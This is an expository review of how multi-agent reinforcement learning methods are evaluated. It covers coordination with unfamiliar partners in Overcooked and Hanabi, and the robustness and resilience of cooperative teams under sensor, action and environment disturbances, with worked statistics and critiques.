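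State-Blocked Coordination scored well both in self-play and with unfamiliar partners, so an agent can be robust to new partners without losing self-play reward. The researchers tuned its settings separately for each layout, which probably helped. In Forced Coordination, a designer choosing by self-play score would still have picked ordinary self-play, which scored 200 points to State-Blocked Coordination's 193. But ordinary self-play averaged only 10 points with unfamiliar partners, while State-Blocked Coordination averaged 160.

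Kang and colleagues tested seven methods. In Counter Circuit, the correlation between self-play and cross-play scores, calculated from their published averages, is 0.57 across all seven methods but −0.56 when the new method, State-Blocked Coordination, is excluded.

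## Failure with unfamiliar partners

If a cook freezes when its partner walks the other way round a counter, practice in unfamiliar states helps, because the cook can see everything it needs to know. Such practice helps much less when one cook knows something the other can't see. The cooks then have to signal to each other, and each may have learned a different code. Two competent cooks who know the whole kitchen can still fail together if one misreads the other's signal.

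Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to create such situations. In its new layouts, a soup has to match a recipe that only one of the cooks can see. Their experiments used two possible recipes, each with three units of a single ingredient, and a cook could see only two tiles in any direction. A correct soup earned 20 points and a wrong one lost 20. Without that penalty, a cook could ignore its partner and alternate between the two soups.

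The layouts come in three types, each with a simple and a more complex version:

- Grounded Coordination has a button that displays the recipe for a while, at a cost in points.
- Test-Time Protocol Formation has no button, but the cooks see a signal after a correct delivery, so they could work out a code during the game.
- Demo Cook has neither. The cook who knows the recipe can start the soup, and the partner can infer the rest from the ingredient in the pot.

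### A failed episode

Call the cook who sees the recipe Alice and the other one Bob. When Gessler and colleagues watched recorded episodes, they found that self-play pairs communicated by such means as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. Suppose that in Alice's original team this meant "cook this one", and in Bob's it meant "cook the other one". Each team can earn a full score with its own code. If Alice and Bob then play together in Grounded Coordination Simple, an episode might go like this:

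1. The recipe is onion soup, so Alice puts an onion on the middle counter.
2. Bob sees the onion and fills the pot with broccoli.
3. He delivers the soup promptly, and the team loses 20 points.
4. The recipe changes only after a correct delivery, so Alice leaves the onion where it is, and Bob starts another broccoli soup.

The pair loses 200 points on ten soups made this way, but would have earned 200 with a shared code. Neither cook has made a mistake by its own team's standards. In the recordings, unfamiliar pairs kept delivering the wrong soup, and some stalled completely.

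One way to tell this failure from a lack of practice is to ask whether a perfect player in Bob's place would have known what to do. In the Button Game, such a player could always work out the answer from the light bulb. Here, an onion on a counter doesn't reveal which code Alice is using, and Bob can't learn her code by practicing more with a copy of himself. Two careful strangers would give up some reward to use the button. A self-play pair has no reason to, since a private code gives it the same information without that loss. Like the lever worth 0.9 in Hu and colleagues' game, the button is slightly worse for a pair that trained together and much better for strangers.

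### Other-play

Hu and colleagues designed a training method, other-play, to discourage private codes. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping "onion" and "broccoli" everywhere is one example. If $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings and $\phi(\pi_2)$ is the partner's policy after relabelling $\phi$, other-play maximises

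$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[S(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\right]$$

where self-play would maximise $S(\pi_1,\pi_2)$. In practice, each agent gets its own random relabelling at the start of every training episode, so Alice may see an onion where Bob sees broccoli. Suppose the pair has begun to use the code "stand on the left for onion and on the right for broccoli". Whenever their labels differ, Bob cooks the wrong soup. That happens half the time, so the code earns nothing on average and training moves the pair away from it. In the lever game, relabelling shuffles the nine levers worth 1 point but leaves the 0.9 lever alone, so other-play settles on the 0.9 lever.

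However, relabelling two ingredients doesn't remove every code. An onion on the counter can still mean "cook this one" when Bob's labels differ from Alice's, because it looks the same to him as the onions in the dispenser. It can equally mean "cook the other one", since there are only two ingredients. Two separately trained other-play teams could therefore still learn opposite codes. Other-play also requires the designer to know the symmetries in advance, and in Overcooked they differ from layout to layout.

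Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colours and ranks, and score up to 25 points by playing cards in order. The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods, two of which included the extra task of predicting whether a card could be played or discarded.

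| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Basic method with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Card prediction with other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by at most 0.16 points, while the cross-play scores range from 2.5 to 22. Other-play slightly lowered the self-play score in both comparisons, so anyone choosing a training method by that score would have rejected it. One of the basic agents used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while another read the same hint as "play your second card". Some private codes survived other-play. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and relabelling the colours doesn't change that code.

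### Four methods in six kitchens

Gessler and colleagues compared ordinary self-play, state augmentation (practice from states that arose in other agents' games), other-play and fictitious co-play in the new layouts. They trained ten agents with each method. The table gives each method's self-play score, then its cross-play score. The self-play score of 195 in Demo Cook Wide comes from Chirra and colleagues, who reprinted the results.

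| Layout | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-play | Fictitious co-play | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154, −55 | 156, −17 | 122, 4 | 64, 46 | −0.8 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164, −12 | 165, −16 | 121, −9 | 86, 6 | −1.0 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145, −81 | 161, −55 | 121, −3 | 35, 6 | −0.8 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194, −30 | 137, −12 | 175, −11 | 95, 23 | −0.8 |
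| Demo Cook Simple | 172, 36 | 170, 112 | 149, 47 | 22, 1 | 0.4 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195, 40 | 192, 60 | 162, 62 | 45, 13 | 0.2 |

The last column, calculated from these averages, measures how far the two scores put the four methods in the same order. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With $n$ methods and a difference of $d$ places between a method's two ranks, the formula is

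$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In Grounded Coordination Simple, the methods ranked by self-play score are state augmentation, self-play, other-play and fictitious co-play. Ranked by cross-play score, they are fictitious co-play, other-play, state augmentation and self-play. The squared rank differences add up to 18, so Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is $\rho=1-108/60=-0.8$.

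The self-play agents were among the best when playing with copies of themselves, but they averaged −55 with unfamiliar partners. Two cooks who stood still for the whole episode would score zero.

State augmentation made a large difference only in Demo Cook Simple, where it raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112. This fits the layout, in which the uninformed cook has to infer the dish from what its partner carries and puts in the pot (*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2026). An onion in the pot is part of an onion soup whatever code the agents have learned, so a cook that can handle the situation has a good chance of inferring the dish correctly. In Grounded Coordination Ring, state augmentation did not improve cross-play.

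Fictitious co-play had the lowest self-play score in every layout and the highest cross-play score in the first four. Its self-play scores were low partly because these agents never train with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues also used only 24 training partners, a quarter as many as Strouse's team, and suggest that a larger population might help. Forty-six points is also not much, since it equals barely two more correct soups than wrong ones. In Demo Cook Simple, the low self-play score did predict poor cross-play, as the method hardly worked with any partner.

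These correlations are illustrations rather than estimates. Four methods can be ranked in 24 orders, and a random order would give a correlation of −0.8 or lower one time in six. The scores also vary widely, and the cross-play score of −55 has a standard deviation of 124. In both Grounded Coordination Simple and Demo Cook Simple, the self-play scores of the self-play and state augmentation methods differ by only 2 points. If those two methods changed places, the correlations would become −1.0 and 0.8, respectively. The six layouts are also not independent tests, because the same four methods appear in all of them. Even without the correlations, the method with the highest self-play score did not have the highest cross-play score in any of the six layouts.

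### New partners in new kitchens

Fictitious co-play varies the partner and Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC) varies the kitchen. Zhang and colleagues vary both in Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They first train eight agents with CEC. Six of these, each saved early, midway and late in training, become the partners of a new agent, and the other two are held out for testing. With $m$ for the kitchen again, the new agent maximises

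$$J(\pi_c)=\mathbb{E}_{m,\,\pi_p}\left[S(\pi_c,\pi_p;m)\right]$$

The researchers first tested it in the foraging game, which has two goals and rewards the two players only while both stand on the same one. As with the levers, the difficulty is knowing which one the partner will choose. They compared four methods under every combination of familiar or new partners and familiar or new goal locations.

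Self-play, fictitious co-play, CEC and CECP all did well with a familiar partner and familiar goal locations, so a benchmark that tested only that condition would have given them about equal scores. When the goals moved, self-play and fictitious co-play failed. CEC still did well with the new locations but earned less reward with a new partner. Only CECP did well when both the partner and the locations were new, and CEC earned about half as much reward as CECP in that condition.

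Agents trained in thousands of kitchens can still have conventions. Zhang and colleagues looked for them in Overcooked by putting their CEC agents in identical positions. In the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, with an onion in hand, some agents preferred to go up and start a clockwise loop, while others preferred to go right and start an anticlockwise one. Training in varied kitchens rules out a fixed rule such as "always go up", but it doesn't determine which agent gives way to the other.

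In Overcooked, the researchers measured cross-play in the five original layouts and in 100 more kitchens from the generator, all held out from CECP's training. CECP had the highest average in the original layouts, even though five of the competing methods trained a separate agent for each layout. In the 100 new kitchens, where those five methods failed, CECP scored higher than CEC.

Each of the 73 people in the human study played in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, with one 200-timestep game with each of six agents, in random order. Four of the agents had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. CECP and CEC had not, yet CECP earned the most reward in both kitchens. This is good evidence that training in the test kitchen can matter less than experience with varied partners and places. It is weaker evidence about how agents perform with people in truly new kitchens, because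 nobody played in the 100 generated ones, and the generator reuses the walls of the original layouts.

CECP agents also changed their behavior depending on the partner. In one Coordination Ring position, the agent holds an onion, the upper pot already contains two and the nearer pot contains one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tended to use the nearer pot, presumably leaving the last onion to its partner. With a partner saved early in training, it more often walked to the upper pot and completed a soup by itself. Each choice is sensible only with the right partner. The researchers found this difference by comparing action probabilities, because the reward alone doesn't show it.

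More varied training partners don't necessarily produce a better agent. On a measure of how much agents' actions differ in the same state, the training population for CoMeDi, a rival method, averaged 0.43 over the original layouts and CECP's averaged 0.30, yet CECP did better with people. But CoMeDi's partners had all learned in a single kitchen, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

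### Do three kinds of score rank methods alike?

In the State-Blocked Coordination of Kang and colleagues, the partner that avoids a chosen state $\tilde s$ learns from the ordinary reward $r$ minus a penalty that grows as it comes closer:

$$\tilde r=r-\frac{\alpha}{\lVert s-\tilde s\rVert+\epsilon}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Blocking a state that the job requires, such as picking up a plate, would produce a useless partner, so the method gradually chooses such states less often. The agent itself never receives the penalty. Removing the penalised partners from training lowered the cross-play score in Counter Circuit from 168 to 38.

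In the simplest game, four agents start at the centre of a five-by-five grid and have to reach four different goals. Any of the 24 possible assignments of agents to goals works, so an agent's success depends on which one its partners follow. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 990 points with their own team and 77 with unfamiliar partners (cross-play). State-Blocked Coordination scored 982 and 957. All six methods tested scored between 942 and 990 with their own teams, and three of them beat State-Blocked Coordination on that measure, but none of the other five reached 240 with unfamiliar partners.

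In Overcooked, the team also tested the agents with 40 people, who played one-minute games in all five original layouts. The table shows the results for six methods, averaged over the layouts. E3T is self-play with a partly random partner, and MEP rewards training partners for differing from each other. GAMMA trains agents with partners that a generative model produces.

| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Soups per game with a person |
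|---|---|---|---|
| State-Blocked Coordination | 306 | 279 | 2.9 |
| Ordinary self-play | 280 | 154 | 1.2 |
| Fictitious co-play | 222 | 224 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 188 | 126 | 2.6 |
| GAMMA | 148 | 153 | 1.4 |
| MEP | 102 | 108 | 2.1 |

State-Blocked Coordination ranks first in self-play, in cross-play and with people. The other methods rank quite differently with people than in self-play or cross-play. The ordinary self-play method is second in self-play but last with people, while E3T is fifth in cross-play but second with people. The rank correlation between self-play and cross-play results is 0.89, but the correlation with human results is only 0.09 for self-play and 0.03 for cross-play.

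Much of this depends on one layout, Asymmetric Advantages, which dominates the averages because three of the six methods score about 500 there in self-play and MEP scores only 40. Without it, the correlation between self-play and cross-play falls from 0.89 to 0.09. Cross-play then has a correlation of 0.46 with the human results and self-play 0.23, although the human results still include all five layouts. Six methods are too few to tell which of these correlations are more accurate. But the results do show that a ranking over several layouts can change completely when one is left out, and that a method's cross-play score can't safely replace a trial with people.

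### How narrow a test is cross-play?

Agents in cross-play usually share the same code, network design and training method, so an agent may do well with these partners and badly with others. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) calls this intra-algorithm cross-play and adds an inter-algorithm version, in which the partners are trained with other methods. When Kang and colleagues ran an inter-algorithm test in Overcooked, most of the earlier methods scored substantially lower than they had with partners trained by the same method.

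Whether this is a fault depends on the test's purpose. Hu and colleagues had in mind designers who work separately but agree on a learning method, such as firms whose self-driving cars will meet on the road. For those designers, another run of the same method is the right test partner. The remaining worry is that two firms would write different code from the same description of the method.

In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents trained with different versions of other-play cooperate as well as agents trained with the same version. They wrote 22 versions that differed in details such as network type, number of layers and learning rate schedule, and trained each with eight seeds in Yokai, a cooperative game that other researchers had proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They dropped eleven versions that played too poorly even with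 themselves. Among the remaining eleven, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

For other-play in this game, ordinary cross-play was a good substitute for the more demanding test. Wolski and colleagues note that they tried only one game and one coordination method. Other-play is designed to remove arbitrary choices, so a method that leaves more of them in might be more sensitive to the details of the code. The experiment also doesn't address partners who never agreed to use other-play, including all human partners.

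In Hu and colleagues' Hanabi study, cross-play scores only partly predicted how well agents would play with people. Twenty members of a board game club played with the best other-play agent and with a leading self-play agent. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in seed, but 9.15 with people, and 85% of its games with people ended early because the team had made too many mistakes. The other-play agent averaged 15.75 with people, and 45% of its games ended early for the same reason. Cross-play had also ranked the other-play agent higher, but the self-play agent's high cross-play score did not indicate how badly it would do with people.

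A fairer test might use better partners. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, ranked five training methods by their results with people in two Overcooked kitchens, then checked which simulated partners gave the same ranking. The figures are rank correlations with the human results:

| Simulated partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |
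| Behaviour cloning partners | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Ordinary self-play ranked last with every kind of partner, including people, but the order of the stronger methods varied. In Counter Circuit, COLE, which trains with an evolving population, ranked first with self-play partners but fourth with people. With only five methods, a few swaps in rank change these correlations a lot.

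To build their partners, the ZSC-Eval researchers add personal tastes to the game's reward. If $f_j$ is 1 when event $j$ happens and 0 otherwise, a partner with tastes $w$ learns from

$$r_w=r+\sum_j w_j f_j$$

A positive weight on handling onions and a negative weight on handling plates might produce a cook who tends to handle onions and avoid plates. For each candidate partner, the researchers train an approximate best response, meaning a teammate suited to that partner. They then select partners whose best responses differ as much as possible, because two cooks may look very different and still need the same kind of help, and testing with both would then add little.

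They also replace the average score with a ratio:

$$\frac{S(\pi_c,\pi_p)}{S(\mathrm{BR}(\pi_p),\pi_p)}$$

This measure divides the agent's score by the score the partner's best teammate would earn, whereas cooperative regret subtracts one from the other. An agent that earns 60 points with a weak partner whose best teammate would earn 80 gets 0.75. If it earns 100 with an expert whose best teammate would earn 200, it gets only 0.5, even though it delivered more soup. Using this measure, Wang and colleagues found that current methods did worse with expert partners than with moderate ones. That weakness may not show in average reward, because experts earn more points themselves.

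The method has two drawbacks as a test of robustness. First, someone still has to choose the events, so the test misses any partner whose odd behaviour isn't on the list, such as one who walks away from the keyboard. Second, the researchers summarise the ratios by averaging only the middle half. This makes the result more stable, but an agent could fail completely with one partner in five and keep the same summary score. They recommend publishing the spread as well, but the range they suggest also covers only the middle half.

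## Performance under noise and after disruption

A team whose members know each other's habits can still fail when a sensor gives false readings, a motor doesn't carry out its command or the weather changes. Li and colleagues ran what is probably the largest test of whether teams with high ordinary scores also do well in such cases. A team's ordinary score is the reward it earns when nothing disturbs it and every agent has the partners it trained with. They trained teams to control simulated robot hands, small drones (quadrotors), traffic and power grids, then disturbed them in 13 ways.

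### During a disturbance and after it

The study's two measures, perturbation robustness and resilience, are both averages of reward. Write $G(\pi,s,u)$ for the discounted reward that a team with joint policy $\pi$ earns on average from state $s$ while disturbance $u$ interferes. For perturbation robustness, the team begins in a usual starting state $s_0$ and the disturbance continues:

$$\text{Robustness}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_0}\left[G(\pi,s_0,u)\right]$$

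For resilience, the team begins in a state $s_u$ that the disturbance produced, and nothing interferes any more:

$$\text{Resilience}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_u}\left[G(\pi,s_u,\text{none})\right]$$

Two quadrotor tasks show that a team can have only one of the two properties, robustness or resilience. In the first, two quadrotors each had to fly to their own goal. The team was not robust, because when Li and colleagues added small misleading errors to its observations, both quadrotors came close to their goals but kept drifting away. It was resilient, because both reached their goals from a disturbed starting state once the errors had stopped.

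In the second task, two quadrotors shared a goal among obstacles. The team was robust to more and larger obstacles, which caused only minor collisions. But it was not resilient when the quadrotors started from disturbed states close to the goal. One accelerated too hard, overshot and had to turn back, and then neither could hold its position. (The paper's appendix swaps the headings of these two cases.) In training, the quadrotors had started far from the goal, where hard acceleration is right, so this failure looks like the same weakness that stalled Overcooked agents in a kitchen full of stray plates.

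Total reward doesn't show how a team recovers from a disruption. Suppose one team earns nothing for 40 timesteps after a disruption and then 5 points per timestep for 60, while another earns 3 points per timestep for all 100. Ignoring the discount, both have a resilience of 300. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) instead compares each disrupted run with an undisturbed one and records when the disruption begins, when performance is lowest and when recovery ends, three times that would distinguish the two teams.

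The two measures may also overlap. Li and colleagues started the resilience tests from states that the trained teams had reached under disturbance. If each team started from its own disturbed states, a team that had resisted the disturbance well would have had less to recover from.

Both measures can also miss bad behaviour that doesn't lower reward. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared methods for training single robots to cope with disturbances. Two of the methods reached 99.6% performance at opening a drawer with a robot arm, but one kept within its limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

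### How the study reached 82,620 runs

The 18 tasks differ a good deal in length and in the number of agents:

| Environment | Tasks | Typical episode | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | 6 | 80 timesteps | Two hands pass an object from palm to palm |
| Quadrotors | 6 | 1,600 timesteps | Two groups fly through each other without colliding |
| Traffic | 3 | 1,000 timesteps | Agents set the signals at 25 crossings |
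| Power grids | 3 | 200 timesteps | Up to 38 solar inverters keep the voltage within limits |

For each task, Li and colleagues started from default settings and changed one at a time, such as the learning rate or the size of the network. Settings like these, which the designer chooses before training, are called hyperparameters. This gave 34 versions, and the researchers trained each from five random seeds. They then evaluated every team in 27 ways: once undisturbed, once during each of the 13 disturbances and once after each of them. The total is

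$$5\times 27\times 18\times 34=82{,}620$$

Most of these runs are therefore repeated tests of the same teams. By this count there were 5 × 18 × 34 = 3,060 trained teams, the more useful number for judging whether teams with higher scores are more robust. The calculation has no separate factor for the three learning algorithms used, and the paper lists 28 alternatives to the default settings, so it isn't clear how the 34 versions divide among the algorithms.

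Twelve of the disturbances come from combining two targets, three levels of malice and two scopes:

| Target | Random | Greedy | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise | The error that most changes the agent's choice at that moment | Errors chosen by a program trained to lower the team's reward |
| Actions | Random actions | The action the agent itself rates worst or is least likely to take | Actions chosen by a program trained to lower the team's reward |

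Each of these six affects either all agents, with a strength $\epsilon$ of 0.1, or a single agent, with a strength of 0.2. For actions, the strength is a probability. The disturbed agent follows

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\pi+\epsilon\,\hat{\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is its usual policy and $\hat{\pi}$ is the disturbing one.

The thirteenth disturbance changes the environment, for example the size of obstacles or the demand for electricity. The researchers drew 50 random variations and recorded the worst result, although their formula takes an average. Some of the varied quantities are part of the reward, such as the penalty for a collision between quadrotors, so a team's score can change even if it flies exactly as before.

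### A link that weakens as disturbances get worse

Teams with higher ordinary scores tended to be more robust and more resilient under mild disturbance, but this link weakened as the disturbance became more severe. The link was strong under environment disturbance, where ordinary scores had a correlation above 0.88 with robustness and above 0.95 with resilience.

For each disturbance, Li and colleagues calculated how strongly the ordinary score correlates with the disturbed score. They then tested whether that correlation depends on severity, measured as the percentage of reward that teams lose. The paper's most prominent figures, 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience, describe how closely the relationship between that correlation and severity follows a straight line. They are easy to misread as correlations between score and robustness. Both figures are positive even though the link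 between ordinary and disturbed scores weakens as severity increases, presumably because the researchers recorded a loss of reward as a negative number.

A straight line can fit perfectly whether the score is a good predictor or a poor one, as two invented cases show:

| Reward lost to the disturbance | Correlation between score and robustness, case 1 | Correlation between score and robustness, case 2 |
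|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.05 |

In both cases, the equivalent of the reported 0.85 would be exactly 1. But the ordinary score predicts robustness under mild disturbance very well in case 1 and hardly at all in case 2.

Based on the squares of the reported figures, severity accounts for roughly 72% of the variation in how score relates to robustness, and 58% in how it relates to resilience. That is a strong pattern for such different tasks. It held separately for random, greedy and learned disturbances, and for disturbances of one agent and of all agents. For the environment disturbance, the figure for robustness was as high as 0.99 but not statistically significant. With one disturbance and three algorithms, there were probably only three data points, which often lie close to a line by chance.

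The weakening may be partly due to losses varying more under harsher disturbances. Performance also has a floor, so if a disturbance stops nearly every team from making progress, the remaining differences between teams are mostly noise, which no measure taken beforehand could predict.

The strong link under mild disturbance has a similar caveat, because the 34 versions probably include incompetent teams as well as good ones. Some versions use poor choices, such as a learning rate ten times the default. In Ruhdorfer's Overcooked data, reward and test results were also correlated across all 12 agents in one kitchen, but not among the eight better ones.

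Li and colleagues advise designers to maximise the ordinary score if they expect small disturbances and to use dedicated robustness methods if they expect large ones. Dedicated methods may help less with large disturbances than this advice suggests. Chen and colleagues tested single agents under 220 kinds and strengths of disturbance, comparing 14 methods designed for robustness with six standard ones. The robust methods led by 10.3 points on a normalised scale at the mildest level, but by only 5.1 at the most severe.

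### Robustness to one disturbance and to another

Li and colleagues measured how strongly teams' performance under one disturbance correlated with their performance under another, for every pair of disturbances. The correlations were high within a category, such as two kinds of observation error, and significantly lower between observation, action and environment disturbances. Good performance with noisy observations is therefore better evidence that a team will cope with other observation errors than that it will cope with faulty motors.

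The difference was statistically significant in a one-way analysis of variance, which checks whether groups differ more than the spread within them would suggest. The test statistic was $F(2,153)=9.53$ for robustness and $F(2,153)=14.51$ for resilience, both with $p<0.001$. A second test compared disturbances of a single agent with disturbances of all agents and gave $F(1,142)=4.36$ for robustness and $F(1,142)=7.00$ for resilience, both with $p<0.05$.

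The numbers in brackets imply that the first test used 156 correlations, but 13 disturbances form only 78 different pairs, so the researchers seem to have counted every pair twice. Counting each pair once would reduce the two test statistics to about 4.7 and 7.1, which would still be significant at the 5% level. The numbers for the second test imply 144 values, which is the number of cells in a full 12-by-12 table. Halving that count would reduce the test statistics to about 2.1 and 3.5, neither of which would be significant.

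There is reasonably good evidence that robustness doesn't carry over between categories, but only weak evidence that it doesn't carry over between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all agents. This last comparison also changes two things at once, because the disturbance is twice as strong when it affects a single agent. The categories are described in the paper as "uncorrelated", but a significantly lower correlation doesn't show that there is none.

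Earlier methods provide some support for both claims. Li and colleagues point to EIR-MAPPO, which trains teams to withstand disturbed actions but leaves them vulnerable to disturbed observations. They also mention M3DDPG, whose agents learn to cope with small disturbances of the whole team but fail when a large one affects a single agent.

Results for single agents are similar but less consistent. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a method may keep performing well as one part of the problem changes increasingly, yet deteriorate sharply when another part changes. Chen and colleagues found that the disturbance a method was designed for didn't reliably predict where it did best. One method designed for observation errors ranked first under both observation errors and disturbed actions. Protection against one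 disturbance therefore sometimes extends to another, but a designer can't tell in advance when it will.

The size of a disturbance also does not show how much harm it will do. For a robot arm guided by camera images, Chen and colleagues found that blur reduced performance to about a third of normal, while a change in brightness that altered the images seven times as much barely reduced it. This is a good reason to measure severity by lost reward.

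Real disruptions can also happen at the same time. When Chen and colleagues combined several disturbances in two tasks, performance was worse than under any single one, and even the strongest methods fell below half their normal score. Li and colleagues tested their 13 disturbances separately, so their results may overestimate performance in an event such as an earthquake that breaks sensors and power lines at once.

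### Why the algorithms differ

The three algorithms had similar robustness and resilience overall, but MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) handled disturbed actions better than the other two. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) and HAPPO, a related method for teams of unlike agents, were better at handling disturbed observations.

Li and colleagues attribute the first difference to how the algorithms explore. A MADDPG agent learns one definite action for each situation, and the algorithm adds random noise to that action throughout training, so the team practises with slightly wrong actions until the end. MAPPO and HAPPO agents learn probabilities for their actions and get a small bonus for keeping their choices varied. They behave quite randomly at first, but by the end of training they choose nearly the same action every time in a given situation, so they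 have had little recent practice with anything else.

This is plausible, and it fits the Overcooked result that agents improve in the situations they practise. The explanation for observations is less convincing. The researchers credit the centralised critic of MAPPO and HAPPO, a network that estimates future reward from the whole team's situation during training, but MADDPG also trains with centralised critics.

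The difference also weakens the study's main pattern. Under disturbed actions, severity correlated only weakly with the strength of the link for robustness (0.37, $p=0.19$). After the researchers removed the MADDPG results as outliers, the correlation rose to 0.69 for robustness and reached 0.91 for resilience. They had a reason for the removal, but they found it after seeing the data. A designer who doesn't know which algorithm produced a team can't make the same correction.

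### Settings that raised all three measures

In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a single hyperparameter had a greater effect than switching algorithms. In the most sensitive tasks, one change moved the ordinary score by up to 190%, but robustness by up to 1,123% and resilience by up to 1,058%. A designer watching only the ordinary score could easily miss a large change in robustness or resilience.

On average, though, the settings that helped tended to help all three measures:

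| Setting | Average result in the 18 tasks | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Critic learns faster than the network that chooses actions | Better | None reported |
| Leaky ReLU instead of ReLU as the activation function | Better | Weaker in combination |
| Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) switched off | Better | Much worse for simulated walking robots |
| PopArt, which rescales reward estimates, switched off | Better | Much worse for simulated walking robots |
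| A separate network for each agent | Better | Sharing one network is better for traffic and in StarCraft |
| More exploration | Better for MAPPO and HAPPO | Depends on the task for MADDPG |

GAE, which blends short-term and long-term estimates of how good an action was, is standard, so Li and colleagues checked their surprising result in other benchmarks. In one task with a four-legged walking robot, switching GAE off lowered the ordinary score from 12,256 to 8,253. They suggest that GAE works well when rewards come steadily, as in walking, and adds errors when rewards are irregular, as with the robot hands. These checks measured only the ordinary score.

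Their proposed explanation for ReLU is that some units stop responding during training, so training no longer corrects them. An unusual observation can then reactivate such a unit and feed an error into the network. Leaky ReLU units never stop responding completely. If this is right, the fault would not show in the ordinary score until something unusual happened.

Li and colleagues then chose the best combination of settings for each task. On average, these combinations raised the ordinary score by 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34% compared with the defaults. When they used the same settings with ERNIE, a method designed to make teams robust, the gains were 89.43%, 65.83% and 82.96%.

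For single settings, the paper calculates percentages relative to what default training had achieved:

$$\frac{R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{default}}}{R_{\text{default}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

If an untrained team earns −100 points, a default team 100 and the new team 205, the new team gains 105 points over the default team. That is 52.5% of the 200-point gap between the default and untrained teams. If the combined figures are scaled the same way, the 34.78% and the 52.60% have different denominators, so they don't show that robustness improved by fewer points than the ordinary score.

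The three gains also don't show that raising the score makes a team robust. The researchers picked the combination with the best total of all three measures, so they would have passed over any combination that raised the score but ruined robustness. In one of their examples, tuning for the ordinary score made a team significantly less robust and less resilient. The gains do show that the default settings were far from the point where a designer has to worsen one measure to improve another. The ERNIE result is somewhat stronger evidence because the researchers had chosen the settings using other methods, though on the same tasks.

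### Early stopping

Training usually ends after a fixed number of steps, and researchers keep the final version of the team. Li and colleagues instead evaluated teams regularly during training and kept the version with the highest sum of ordinary score, robustness and resilience. This method, which they call early stopping, raised the ordinary score by 2.85%, robustness by 13.62% and resilience by 2.48%.

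Some of this benefit comes from the selection itself. The final version is one of the candidates, so the selected version can't have a lower sum than the final one in the evaluations used for selection. Chance also raises the selected version's sum. If a team stopped changing but its measured sum fluctuated with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 20 evaluations would still be about 9 points above the average. Only a new evaluation of the saved version would remove that advantage.

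Li and colleagues observed that robustness and resilience kept changing after the ordinary score had levelled off, which is why early stopping can help. During that phase, the score is nearly constant, so it doesn't indicate which version of the team is most robust. This may be why robustness improved so much more than the other two measures.

### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust training teaches agents to maximise reward in the worst of a set of similar environments, rather than in one simulated environment. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to teams whose members train together but later act on their own observations.

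In value factorisation, each agent learns a value for each of its own actions, and a rule combines the agents' values into a value for the whole team. VDN adds the agents' values. QMIX allows any combination in which a higher individual value never lowers the team's value, and QTRAN is even more flexible. The methods work if the team gets its best joint action when each agent picks its own highest-valued action.

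That can go wrong if each agent prepares for its own worst case. Qu and colleagues give an example with two agents, two actions and two possible environments:

| First agent, second agent | Reward in environment A | Reward in environment B | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1, action 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Action 1, action 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Action 2, action 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
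| Action 2, action 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

When these rewards are split between the agents, the first agent's worst-case values are 0 for action 1 and 0.1 for action 2, and the second agent's are 0.5 and 0.4. The first agent therefore picks action 2 and the second picks action 1, which guarantees the team only 0.6, because each agent has guarded against a different environment. If both agents' values are instead derived from the team's worst case (the last column), their separate choices lead to a joint action that guarantees 0.7.

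In the simpler of two versions, called contamination, the agents assume that with probability $\rho$ anything at all may happen next. If the worst possible state is worth nothing, the value they learn to predict is

$$y=r+\gamma(1-\rho)\,Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}',\bar{\mathbf{a}}')$$

where $Q_{\text{tot}}$ is the team's value after the next observations $\mathbf{h}'$ if every agent picks its highest-valued action. The other version limits how far the probabilities of the next events can move from those in training, measured by total variation distance, and needs an additional network.

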